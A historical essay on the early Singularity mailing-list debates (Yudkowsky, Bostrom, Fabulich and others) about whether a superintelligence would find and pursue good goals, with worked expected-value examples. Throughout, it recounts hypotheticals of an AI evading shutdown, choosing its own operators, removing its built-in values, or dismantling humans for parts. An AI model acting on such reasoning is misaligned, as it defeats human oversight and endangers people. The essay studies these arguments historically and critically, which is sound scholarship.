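# Intelligence, goals and morality in the early Singularity debates

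## What was being argued about, by whom, and in what terms?

Between about 1998 and 2008, a loose group of futurists, programmers and philosophers argued, mostly on email lists, over whether a machine that kept making itself more intelligent would also become good. Some expected that it would, because a mind far above the human level should see more clearly than people do what is right, and then act on it. Others came to think that how well a machine achieves its goals is separate from whether those goals are good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its best-known form in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis. The questions were old ones in moral philosophy, but the people now asking them expected such a machine within their own lifetimes, and a few meant to build it.

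### The lists and the people

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, researchers, philosophy graduates and libertarians, with Max More as the prime mover. Their mailing list began in 1991. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2012) credits the list with hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. He thought that everything before 1998 was private. Wei Dai, a regular on these lists, replied that the archive goes back to 1996, and Muehlhauser agreed that he had probably got the year wrong. In either case, the public archive starts some years after the list did, and earlier versions of these arguments may be in the private messages.

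In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, announced a second mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about and had little patience for talk. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) affectionately describes the Extropians as very clever people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", then repeats three complaints about them: they said too little about what to do now, too few of them had the means to do anything, and too many of their posts were poor. For a time, the new list barred philosophy, ethics and morality, apart from brief mentions, and referred those topics back to the Extropians.

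The first message on the SL4 mailing list went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the level that covered superintelligence and whatever might follow from it. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the shock levels were supposed to measure which ideas about the future a person could take in stride, though most people used them for the ideas that fascinated them. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced matters to going over the basics again. SL4 shared many participants with the Extropians, and its chat room page mentions a considerable overlap with the Extropians' chat room.

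In September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how institutes such as ExI and Foresight had found their first funders and volunteers, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its tax filings, the institute said its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital, to describe AI behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

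Six participants matter most for the argument about goals:

- Yudkowsky wrote the longest designs for a self-improving AI, and at first trusted a superintelligence to find the right goals for itself.
- Bostrom posted to the Extropians list, and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company, and became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007.
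- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines that would learn to value human happiness.
- J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, thought that machines might come to be more moral than their makers.
- Hal Finney was a programmer and cryptographer; CryptoCoinsNews remembers him as the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction.

### The Singularity and the seed AI

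The lists took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, whose 1993 essay used it for the point at which minds greater than human ones take over shaping the future. In September 1998 the Extropians debated the idea with Vinge, and part of the exchange survives in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Finney's post of 7 September discussed the popular analogy that people are to posthumans as insects are to people. Insects understand nothing of human society, so by that analogy people can understand nothing of posthumans. Anyone who accepts this without qualification can say nothing useful about what a posthuman mind would want, so the whole later argument over goals assumes that the analogy fails somewhere.

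Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, used the word "Singularity" more narrowly, to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He proposed to get there by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it passes the human level. He named Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to circuit design, as the best existing example. He wanted a working seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise come first, but neither date was met.

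In that plan, the machine improves itself until "it can decide what to do next". It must decide by some standard, and if its programmers did not supply one, the standard must come from somewhere else.

Two years later, Yudkowsky's (2001) book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* explained why self-improvement makes the standard so pressing. An ordinary AI with bad aims needs people's cooperation to get anything done, and people can shut it down if it misbehaves. Yudkowsky asked designers not to count on either constraint. They were to assume that the seed AI would go from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours and end up with advanced nanotechnology, and that nobody would have the chance to correct a fatal mistake in the first version. On those assumptions, only the AI's own goals restrain it. Nor could designers rely on keeping it ignorant or feeding it false beliefs, since a mind that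 keeps growing will outgrow both. And because the AI can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, the goals they give it must last through drastic changes in its intelligence and its view of the world.

Yudkowsky defended these assumptions by comparing them to the planning of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many cars will cross as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them heavy trucks. Like the engineer, Yudkowsky was planning for a demanding case, but he also thought the fast scenario was the most likely one, and readers could disagree with him about that. Someone who expects machines to improve slowly, with people there to notice errors, will still care about the machines' goals but has less reason to think that everything depends on the first version.

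### Goals and the machinery behind them

Participants in the debate came to use "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict the world and find actions that achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. Choosing this definition favors one side of the debate, because it leaves out wisdom and moral insight, which many people would count as part of intelligence. Nobody can show by definition alone that a very capable machine would lack them.

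Yudkowsky defines a goal as a mind's description of some state of the world, which leads the mind to take actions it predicts will bring that state about. Most goals depend on others. His example is a person going to work. She opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives there to do her job, and does her job to make money. Each of these is a subgoal, valued only because she predicts it will lead to the next. If she loses her keys, she may take the train and feel no loss of principle, because driving never mattered to her in itself. For most people money is also a subgoal, wanted for the food and housing it buys. The chain has to end somewhere in a supergoal, which she values for itself.

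The value of a subgoal can be calculated, at least on paper. Suppose the consequences of getting to work have a value of 23.75 and the consequences of not getting there have a value of 8.94. The mind chooses to get to work, which has a value equal to the difference, 14.81. If finding the car keys has an 83 per cent chance of leading to getting to work, then finding them takes on 83 per cent of that value, or 12.29. It keeps this value only while getting to work is valuable and the prediction holds. On a Sunday, when there is no value in getting to work, finding the keys gains no value from that goal.

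The scheme describes a designed mind, and Yudkowsky did not claim that people calculate like this. He wrote that one might place a person's supergoals among her stated principles, her emotions, or her pleasures and pains, and he saw no clear way to choose between these. The scheme is a simplification when applied to people, and arguments from human motives to machine motives, or the reverse, share that weakness.

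If a commuter drives to work to earn enough money to live on, having that money is the content of her goal. The goal architecture is the machinery by which a mind represents, acquires, applies and revises its goals. In the commuter, it links the money to the drive, would make her stop driving if the job ended, and determines whether she could stop caring about money altogether. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, Yudkowsky's 2001 book is about architecture rather than content. He chose that emphasis deliberately. He considered the moral conclusions people argue about secondary, and thought the hard part was the mental machinery they use to argue, which goes unnoticed because everyone has it.

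### Hume on reason and the passions

The scheme goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. By reasoning, a man can learn that a certain road leads to Edinburgh, but he won't take it unless he wants to be there. In Hume's view, people are moved by passions, his word for desires, aversions and feelings generally, and they use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want. On this account a desire can be called unreasonable only indirectly, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or when the person chooses means that won't work. Without such an error, even a monstrous preference is not contrary to reason. Hume was writing about people, and philosophers have disputed his view ever since, most notably Kant, who held that reason can move the will by itself.

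Yudkowsky illustrates the same split between beliefs and goals with a sponge. A mind that wants the sponge wet, and knows what water does, puts it in water. A mind that wants it wet but believes that fire makes sponges wet sets it alight. A mind that wants it burnt but believes that water burns things puts it in water. An onlooker who sees only the sponge going into the water cannot tell whether the mind wanted it wet or burnt. More knowledge would change what the second and third minds do, but it would give none of the three a reason to want something else.

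### What earlier writers had said about machine goals

People had worried about powerful machines long before the lists existed. lukeprog's timeline runs from 1863, when Samuel Butler warned that machines would become the dominant race, to 1993, when Vinge argued that no one could keep a superintelligence locked up. Much of it is about machines gaining power, not about what goals they would have. Alan Turing, quoted there from 1951, expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and take control, but he does not say in that passage what they would want to do with it. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) does deal with goals. Its robots are ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they do this so thoroughly that they meddle in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The fault lies in the goal they were given, and they do more harm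 as they get better at pursuing it.

The statistician I. J. Good came closest to the later debate. His IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He said that whether this led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that it would be important "to give them the aim of serving human beings". A collection of quotations, *Irving John Good*, places this sentence on page 17 of the lecture. Good (1962) addressed the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), opens by claiming that human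 survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

The timeline includes two more of Good's remarks. In 1970, as lukeprog quotes him, Good doubted that people could rely on switching the machine off, because it could arrange to choose its own operators. He thought it better to watch its "motivation", as one should with politicians. By 1982 he was wondering whether to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of ethics, which philosophers had failed to settle in 2,500 years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised a different worry in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names* (Minsky 1984). He wrote that a master who leaves a servant free to choose the means is exposed to accidents, and to more of them as the range of methods grows. The master may also learn too late that the servant has misread his goals.

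lukeprog's timeline makes the early writing look a little closer to later ideas than it was, because he picked passages that resemble those ideas and some of his headings apply Bostrom's terms to books that only partly fit them. Still, two of Good's suggestions differ in a way that mattered later. In his 1959 suggestion the designers give the machine its aim, whereas in his 1982 suggestion they build the machine and ask it what is right. The machine might find the answer, but Good does not explain why it would then care about it.

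### Three questions that ran together

People on the lists often argued about the morals of a superintelligence as if they were a single question. Yudkowsky's phrase about a machine that can "decide what to do next" shows how easily several questions can be treated as one. To decide well, the machine has to find out what is worth doing, be motivated to do it, and stay motivated after its next redesign. A mind could meet any one of these requirements and fail another.

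A smarter mind would certainly be better at judging what is good where that depends on facts. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A better mind could settle the dispute by looking at the evidence. It is much less clear what it could find out about a dispute that remained after both sides agreed on the facts. That depends on whether there is an objective morality, meaning moral truth that holds whatever anyone wants or believes, and the participants disagreed about that.

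One question was whether an AI that understood what is good would also want to do it. A swindler may understand decency better than his victims do without wanting to be decent. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in AI design between building an AI that can learn Friendliness and building one that wants to learn it. He thought that the ability to learn it was probably the harder problem in absolute terms. But in his view, anyone who built an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved most of that problem, whereas nothing in ordinary AI work would make the AI want to learn Friendliness.

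Another question was whether a seed AI's goals would stay the same as it improved. People's aims change as they grow up, mostly without their choosing. A seed AI would be able to read and edit its own goals, so it might keep them more firmly than any person could, or lose them through one bad revision made while it was still fairly stupid. Answering this question doesn't help with the other two, because a machine whose goals never changed would keep a bad goal as reliably as a good one.

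## Why did Yudkowsky at first expect a superintelligence to find the right goals?

Yudkowsky first proposed that a self-improving machine should work out its own standard for deciding what to do next. In 1998 and early 1999 he wanted programmers to build an AI that looked for correct answers to every question, including what to aim at, and to keep their own values out of it. He distrusted human goals, and he also believed he had found a line of reasoning by which a mind with no goals could arrive at some. Most of that reasoning holds up, but it needs one more premise before it favours any action over another, and he took that premise from a belief about what intelligence does to people.

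### A mind that starts with nothing

The idea appeared before the design, in a post Yudkowsky wrote on 14 December 1996 in a thread about vegetarianism. He said that people act on goals that evolution produced, and on others that culture passes on and that trace back to the evolved ones. He then asked whether a mind that reasons perfectly but gives no goal any value in advance would ever correctly come to value something. He thought it would value at least one thing, finding out what the ultimate goal is, because a mind has to identify that goal before pursuing it, whatever it turns out to be. The search is therefore a subgoal of a supergoal that the mind doesn't yet know. He called this an "Interim Meaning of Life".

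He also said that the search would end when the mind reached a goal of positive value whose chain of justifications contained no remaining "if". The interim goal fails that test because it presupposes that some goal with positive value exists. Yudkowsky presented this, with a "Tada!", as a complete definition of the meaning of life, and said that it was no harder to understand than the architecture of the Automated Mathematician, another of Lenat's programs. But the definition does not guarantee that such a goal exists, so a perfect reasoner might search forever.

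*Singularity of another kind* (Hughes, 1998) quotes a later remark in which Yudkowsky said he wanted a supergoal from pure logic because he did not trust the goals people are born with. He wrote that these goals are left over from the days of hunter-gatherer tribes and serve evolution's ends more than our own. In his view, a man who puts his own survival first may think he is being cagey and selfish, but he is only embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings".

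Hughes answered that the logic came out of the same evolved brain and was therefore just as arbitrary. He would not stake his life on it, or give up his existence for an intelligence that was only "arguably" greater, since speed and complexity do not necessarily make a mind wiser. Calling logic arbitrary seems too strong if he meant logic in general, because people can check a proof against other proofs, and a prediction against what happens, whatever their brains evolved to do. But Yudkowsky wanted to derive a goal from logic, and it's hard to see how anyone could check a goal in the same way without already having some view of what is worth wanting.

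### The Prime Directive

By the time of that exchange Yudkowsky had built the idea into a design. On 7 September 1998 he announced a half-finished draft, about 210K long, titled *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with alternative titles including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". The draft (Yudkowsky, 1998) covered memory, self-awareness and self-enhancement, and had a section on what he called Interim Goal Systems. An AI with an Interim Goal System starts without fixed goals and derives provisional ones by reasoning. Another section was headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws".

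The Prime Directive was a rule for programmers: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The laws in the heading are the three that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. They forbid robots to harm people, make them obey orders, and let them protect themselves only where that does not conflict with the first two laws. Yudkowsky called such built-in orders "coercions". A programmer enforces a coercion with special code, without giving the AI a reason it could examine.

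The novelist and critic Damien Broderick told him to calm down, because nobody had ever taken the Three Laws seriously, least of all Asimov. Yudkowsky replied by quoting Asimov, who had written that people working in AI sometimes told him the laws would serve as a good guide. Yudkowsky was just as worried about the venture capitalists, marketers and managers who had picked up the idea from fiction. Broderick had recommended John Sladek's comic novels, in which robots run amok in spite of Asimov's laws. Yudkowsky had read them and found them very funny, but he thought they taught the wrong lesson. Readers would come away wanting to add more restraints, but in his view the restraints themselves would drive a machine insane. His post asserts this more than it argues for it. He wrote that an irrational order makes an AI irrational, and that the irrationality will then turn up somewhere its makers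 did not expect.

Broderick's better objection, after the one about Asimov, was that the Prime Directive showed "a touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency". When Yudkowsky did not see what he meant, Broderick explained that a limited mind cannot know in advance what another intelligence will regard as arbitrary, illogical or untruthful, or even what it will think itself at another time. His example was a person who considers it illogical and dangerous to walk towards the horizon, because sooner or later one falls off the edge of the world. That person would drop the objection on learning that the world is round.

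In his answer of 12 September, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that programmers might as well put in any coercions they liked. He said he had never claimed that the directive was easy, or even possible, to follow, but programmers should try and should never break it deliberately. He then reworded it to begin "No damn coercions and no damn lies". Beyond that, he told programmers to triple-check the reasoning about goals, make sure the AI knew it was fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind".

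The rewording answers part of Broderick's objection. The first version required programmers to recognise arbitrary goals in order to keep them out, and Broderick was right that they could not do this reliably. The second mostly required them not to give orders or tell lies, which a limited mind can do. The objection also applies to built-in laws, because their supporters would have to know which laws were safe. It still applies to the triple-checking, since three programmers who share a mistaken idea of good reasoning will all pass the same bad step, and an honest programmer can still tell the AI something false.

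Yudkowsky took the rule literally. When Michael Lorrey suggested telling the AI to pursue its own rational self-interest, Yudkowsky replied that programmers were not supposed to "tell" the AI anything, adding that he was speaking as a programmer, not a moral philosopher. Good intentions did not reassure him, since he thought moral altruism had done more damage in the world than greed and stupidity. Lorrey pointed out that the machine "must have at least ONE primary goal". Yudkowsky agreed that it might need one, but said the programmer did not have to force it on the machine.

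### From no goals to a goal

Yudkowsky had claimed on the list that any goal system of a certain logical kind would produce goals of its own, whatever goals it began with, and that he had a formal result showing this. Bostrom, who wanted to give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, replied "What?!?" On 24 February 1999, Yudkowsky wrote out how such a system was supposed to produce its own goals.

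Yudkowsky begins his derivation with an AI that has no goals. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, a statement labeled P, or every goal has a value of exactly zero. The AI does not know which is true, so it gives P an unknown probability *u* and the denial of P a probability of 1 − *u*.

Now suppose the AI has to choose between two actions. If no goal has any value, neither action can lead to anything better than the other does, and the difference between them is zero. If some goal does have value, there may be a difference. The AI weights each case by its probability and adds them up:

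difference between the actions = *u* × (difference if P is true) + (1 − *u*) × 0

The second term is always zero, so the possibility that nothing matters doesn't affect the choice. The unknown *u* multiplies everything that is left, so it can shrink the difference between the two actions but can't reverse it. An action that comes out ahead when *u* is 0.9 also comes out ahead when *u* is 0.001. The two actions would tie only if the AI were completely certain that nothing had value.

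The AI can therefore always choose as if some goal had value. Yudkowsky insisted on "act as if" and rejected "assume". An AI that thinks existence is probably pointless can keep that belief and still make the same choices as one that is sure there is a point. This improves on the 1996 version, in which he presupposed that a worthwhile goal existed, but it gives up the claim that the goal's value is positive. The AI of 1999 does not know the content of its goal, which he calls G, and knows only that G's value is not zero. G could be a state of the world to bring about or one to prevent.

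To get from G to an action, the AI needs knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to learn, and to reason about its own reasoning, will have or form rules of thumb that apply to goals in general. One such rule is that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. If the AI applies that rule to G, it acquires a reason to think about G, even though nobody gave it a goal. Yudkowsky called this a trivial case. Two days later, in a comparison of two AI designs, *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he mentioned a larger one. His system ordinarily connected the value of G with the idea that superintelligence is more useful than present intelligence. An AI that did not know what it was for would have reason to help create a superintelligence, which would be better placed to find out and to do something about it.

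Human purposes could enter the AI's reasoning the same way. Suppose programmers tell the AI what humans are and what happiness is, and the AI also knows that they have given it the statement "make humans happy". Yudkowsky thought that even if they meant this as an order, the AI would treat it as information and work out its own value for that goal, "probably but not necessarily positive", with somewhat different priorities from those they intended. The imposed goal and the derived one could then conflict, and he worried that even a small difference in priority between them might drive the AI insane. He saw no way to prevent this in an AI that reasoned about itself and learned from observation, so it seemed better to him to impose no goal at all.

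This mattered in practice because programmers would have to protect an imposed goal, which Yudkowsky called "Arbitrary", with special code, and then write more code to monitor that code. They could protect a derived goal by explaining it in greater detail. He expected explanation to make the AI cautious too. If it understood how a mistake in changing its goals could lead to unlimited catastrophe, it would leave them alone until it was superintelligent, when he supposed it would no longer make such mistakes.

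In the same post he told Bostrom that he would be a lot happier if Bostrom "manipulated the heuristics and knowledge base" to get the goals he wanted. This is surprising, because the scheme was meant to keep human values out of the machine. Programmers who choose what the AI knows, and which rules of thumb it starts with, strongly influence what it concludes. They may do so without lying or coercion, and they may not notice. Broderick's objection applies here too, because a limited mind cannot tell which of its harmless-looking assumptions will later determine the machine's purpose.

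Yudkowsky later repeated this claim in a list of questions and answers for general readers, giving a flat "Yes" to the question of whether an AI could reason from a blank slate to goals with value. Long afterwards, an admirer reposted the passage on LessWrong under the title *Real meaning of life has been found*, and a commenter raised the obvious difficulty. If the AI has no goals, why does it carry out the calculation? And if it discovers that it should have a particular goal, why would that move it to act?

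Yudkowsky's expectation depended partly on how the AI was built. Its programmers designed it to compute the value of its options and choose the one with the most value, so it starts with a goal architecture but no goal content. In his derivation, Yudkowsky works out what such an AI would do before it had made any judgements about value. The programmers have already connected those judgements to its actions, so the derivation does not show that reasoning alone leads to wanting something. Without that connection, the AI could go through every step of the reasoning and still do nothing.

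### Testing it with numbers

The figures below are illustrative, since Yudkowsky gave none. Let G be the state of the world in which humans are happy. The AI can work towards G or leave it alone. Suppose achieving G is worth +10 if G is good, −10 if G is bad, and 0 if no goal has value, and leaving G alone is worth 0 in every case.

| Probability that no goal has value | Probability that G is good | Probability that G is bad | Expected value of working towards G | Better choice |
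|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | +0.4 | Work towards G |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.003 | +0.04 | Work towards G |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.4 | Leave G alone |

In the first row, the expected value is 0.07 × 10 minus 0.03 × 10, or 0.4. In the second row, the AI is almost certain that nothing matters, and the expected value falls to a tenth of what it was, but the AI makes the same choice. If the AI ignores the possibility that nothing matters and rescales 0.07 and 0.03 to add up to one, it gets 0.7, 0.3 and an expected value of +4, and it still works towards G, so the cancellation works as Yudkowsky said it would.

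The last two rows keep the probability that nothing matters at 0.90, as in the first, but the choice changes because the remaining tenth is divided differently between "G is good" and "G is bad". With an even split, the AI has no reason to choose either way, and if "G is bad" is more likely, it has a reason to leave people unhappy. The stakes matter too. With the first row's probabilities, if G would be three times as bad in the bad case as it would be good in the good case, the sum is 0.7 minus 0.9, so the AI should leave G alone even though G is more likely to be good than bad. The choice depends wholly on an asymmetry between good and bad that the AI must get from somewhere else.

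Yudkowsky could reply that an AI in this position should find out more before acting. This is a good reply, and it was his main idea from 1996 on. In the third row, G is as likely to be good as bad. If the AI first finds out whether G is good, and works towards it only if it is, it gains 10 in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one. The expected value is 0.05 × 10, or +0.5, so inquiry is worthwhile even when the AI has no idea beforehand what it will find.

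That calculation assumes that the AI will act on what it discovers. Suppose it does so nine times in ten and does the reverse the tenth time, leaving G alone when it is good and pursuing it when it is bad. The expected value drops to +0.4. If the AI is as likely to go against its findings as to follow them, the expected value is zero. If it follows them only four times in ten, the expected value is −0.1, and everyone would be better off if the AI had stayed ignorant. The asymmetry therefore no longer concerns whether G is good, but lies in the assumption that a mind that knows what is good is more likely to do it than to do the opposite.

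### Why being smarter was supposed to help

Yudkowsky (1999) made that assumption openly in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he wrote for general readers. It begins by asking what humanity's place in the cosmos is, and answers that our role is to become or create our successors. The question about blank slates comes later, in a section that he explains is about "Why should I get up in the morning?" and not about the purpose of the universe. He meant the argument for people as well as machines. A person who suspects that nothing matters can cancel out that possibility in the same way and get on with the day.

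The premise about intelligence survives in long extracts on a wiki page, *The Singularity*, where a contributor had asked why anyone thought that more intelligence would make it easier to find a "correct" meaning of life. According to the extract, a more intelligent being has a better chance of discovering the true meaning of life, has more power to achieve it, and is more likely to act on it. If there is such a truth, intelligence probably does help in discovering it, and certainly helps in achieving things. But neither of these gives the AI a motive, so the argument depends on the claim that a more intelligent being would be more likely to act on what it discovered.

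Yudkowsky added a note saying that some people disputed this and that they were wrong. He then fell back on the weaker claim that very few people think being more intelligent makes someone less moral. He argued that this was enough to make one option more desirable than another, which lets a mind choose.

The weaker claim can work as arithmetic. Suppose people do right six times in ten and wrong four times in ten, and each right act is worth +10 and each wrong one −10. The expected value of leaving a decision to them is +2. If a superintelligence is just as moral but has a hundred times their power, the expected value is +200. The superintelligence can therefore look like the better choice even if intelligence doesn't improve morality, as long as it doesn't worsen it and people do more good than bad to begin with. If a mind with the same power does right only four times in ten, the expected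 value is −200.

Much therefore depends on where the six in ten comes from. Most people's opinion of clever people is evidence about humans, who differ in intelligence but share nearly everything else, including love for their children and fear of their neighbours' disapproval. If clever people are no less moral than dull ones, that shared inheritance may be the reason. Yudkowsky wanted an AI without it, and chose to start from a blank slate because he distrusted the goals evolution gave us. Yet to get the AI moving in the right direction, he relied on a pattern observed only in creatures that have those goals.

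In another note on the same wiki page, which helps explain the claim, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is more than fast arithmetic, a good memory or winning at chess. He wrote that it also includes self-awareness, wisdom and "the ability to not be stupid", and that it alters every part of a personality. If intelligence is defined this way, it is much more plausible that an intelligent being would act well, because acting well is almost part of what the word means. But the definition doesn't help someone trying to build such a being. A program that gets better at redesigning itself is plainly becoming more intelligent in the narrower sense the debate later settled on, but including wisdom in the definition of intelligence doesn't show that the program will also become wiser.

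One contributor to the wiki page answered more briefly that his "vast and superior intelligence" had deduced that life has no meaning beyond what people assign to it for their own amusement. Someone replied that he had probably got stuck at a local maximum, like a climber on a foothill, and needed to look further afield. Both comments are compatible with the derivation, which implies that the first contributor should carry on as if he were wrong but doesn't specify where he should look.

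### Valuable to whom?

Dan Fabulich raised a more serious challenge on 24 March 1999. Yudkowsky had divided the world into two cases, one in which some goals have value and one in which none do. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) said that this left out the possibility that goals have value to some agents and not to others. His own goals were "very real goals", he wrote, but they had value to him and not to Yudkowsky. If value works that way, the case does not cancel out, because it gives definite instructions, which may differ for each agent.

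Fabulich gave the example of an AI that wants to break him down for spare parts. The AI may value this outcome positively while he values it negatively, and on his account both would be correct. So two intelligent, rational and moral beings could understand each other perfectly and still be right to fight. Fabulich expected the AI to win unless he had become some kind of power himself by then. He concluded that if value is relative in this way, he would be correct not to support the project.

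Fabulich's complaint is not quite right logically. "At least one goal has value" and "no goal has value" do cover every case, provided that each goal has a single value. His real objection is to that assumption. If value depends on both the goal and the agent, then being broken down for parts has one value for the AI and another for Fabulich, and a proof that the AI should act as if something were valuable to *it* doesn't show what is valuable to him. In the numerical example, the AI and Fabulich could fill in the same table for the same outcome and get opposite signs without either being mistaken.

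Yudkowsky replied briefly the same day. He did not want to go over the matter again, partly because the old section on Interim Goal Systems was out of date. He said the system involves no assumption about whether value depends on the observer; the AI simply assumes that one option in any choice is "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. Yudkowsky said he had "decoupled" the Interim Goal System from the concept of objective morality.

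He had also rewritten the Prime Directive as "Maintain choices as the holistic function of reasoning", by which he meant that goals should be spread throughout what the AI knows rather than concentrated in a few symbols. Such goals could re-form if the AI's architecture changed. The new wording doesn't mention arbitrary or untruthful goals, so it avoids Broderick's objection completely. But it also has no bearing on which goals the AI ends up with, since a plan to turn Fabulich into spare parts could be spread through a machine's knowledge as well as a plan to make him happy.

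Yudkowsky's reply preserves the design but gives up the main reason for wanting it. If the AI looks for what is most correct by an objective standard, whatever it finds is correct for everyone, so a person who cares about doing right has a reason to help build it. An AI that looks for what is most correct to itself can still make choices, but Fabulich has no reason to expect them to suit him. He had concluded that he should not support the project if value is relative to an agent, and the reply does not refute this. It explains how the AI could function if value were relative, which Fabulich had not really questioned.

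Yudkowsky also claimed too much for the new assumption when he said it was "enough information to make the choice". Someone who knows that one of two doors is better still doesn't know which to open. The AI in the third row of the table is in the same position, with even odds and no reason to prefer either choice. But Yudkowsky was writing a quick reply on a subject he had said he was tired of, and in February he had been clear that the AI would need knowledge to get from G to any particular choice.

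Even after changing the design, Yudkowsky still hoped for an objective answer. In September 1999, in *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked himself what he wanted and replied, "To serve the ultimate good, yes". He hoped the ultimate good would turn out to be endless growth for every human being, but if it was something else, his allegiance was still to the good.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalls once being sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical". In his April 2001 revision, he still marks this as probably true. He had also been sure that a super-ethical mind would show something like kindness and love, but he now marks that as unknown. He discusses the possibility that superintelligences will have no particular reason to be fond of us and will break us up for spare atoms. Perhaps, he writes, they would be right and we would be wrong, and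 if someone enhanced our minds until we understood the issues, we would agree and commit suicide.

That last step holds only if one answer is correct for everybody. Fabulich had imagined nearly the same scene a year earlier, but in his version the enhanced human could understand the superintelligence's reasons perfectly and still be right to object.

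## Could a mind know what is good and still not pursue it?

Yudkowsky's early argument depended on the claim that a more intelligent mind would be more likely to act on what it discovered about the good. Bostrom had already challenged that claim in December 1998, when the Extropians were arguing over whether people would survive the Singularity. He thought a superintelligence might recognise what is good and still not care about it.

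### The exchange of December 1998

Yudkowsky had argued for bringing about the Singularity partly on the grounds that nobody yet knows what is objectively moral. On 4 December Bostrom replied that everyone on the list knew at least some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a bit of fun. If people already know a few moral truths, they have some basis for judging how the Singularity should happen. Bostrom felt pretty sure, for example, that it would be right to delay it by a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it. He answered the objection that such convictions are accidents of evolution by saying that the laws of physics may also be arbitrary but are still real.

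Yudkowsky preferred to leave such decisions to the machines. In a message that Hughes quoted on 6 December, he said he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew people would die as a result. His reason was that minds created by the Singularity would follow sound moral reasoning and ignore unsound reasoning. He admitted that there would be a real problem if morality did not bind them at all.

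Bostrom thought it could. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered on 6 December, he pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and said he saw no threshold of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but thought that whether it was moved to act on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was. He therefore wanted programmers to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link those drives to a moral system that valued human survival highly.

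The example of wicked clever people helps him only if some of them know they are doing wrong. A clever person with false moral beliefs might reform after learning better, which would be evidence for Yudkowsky. But plenty of people cheat or steal, hide it carefully, and would condemn anyone who did the same to them.

Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that what a machine recognised as good might conflict with its built-in values, and that it might then try to remove the source of the conflict. He said he would prefer to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, when that happened. His objection assumes that recognising the good would itself motivate the machine, which Bostrom had denied.

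Yudkowsky's other objection holds even if Bostrom was right about motives. He asked Bostrom to define "human" and warned that, if the definition was too rigid, people might live for billions of years or far longer, forbidden to move their minds into computers or even to relieve their boredom, and go on screaming after they had lost their minds. He said he would rather die quickly. He also argued that, as the AI developed, any errors in its original values would either cancel out, leading it to make the correct moral choices, or amplify, making it both more intelligent and more insane.

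Errors about facts often cancel out because evidence exposes them. A builder who overestimates the strength of a beam finds out when it breaks. It is less clear what would expose an error of value. Yudkowsky relied on there being a truth about the good that a reasoning mind would gradually approach. Without such a truth, errors of value have no correct answer to converge on. He also left out the possibility that an error simply persists, as it does in his own example of the screaming immortals, where the machine goes on applying the bad definition exactly as its makers wrote it.

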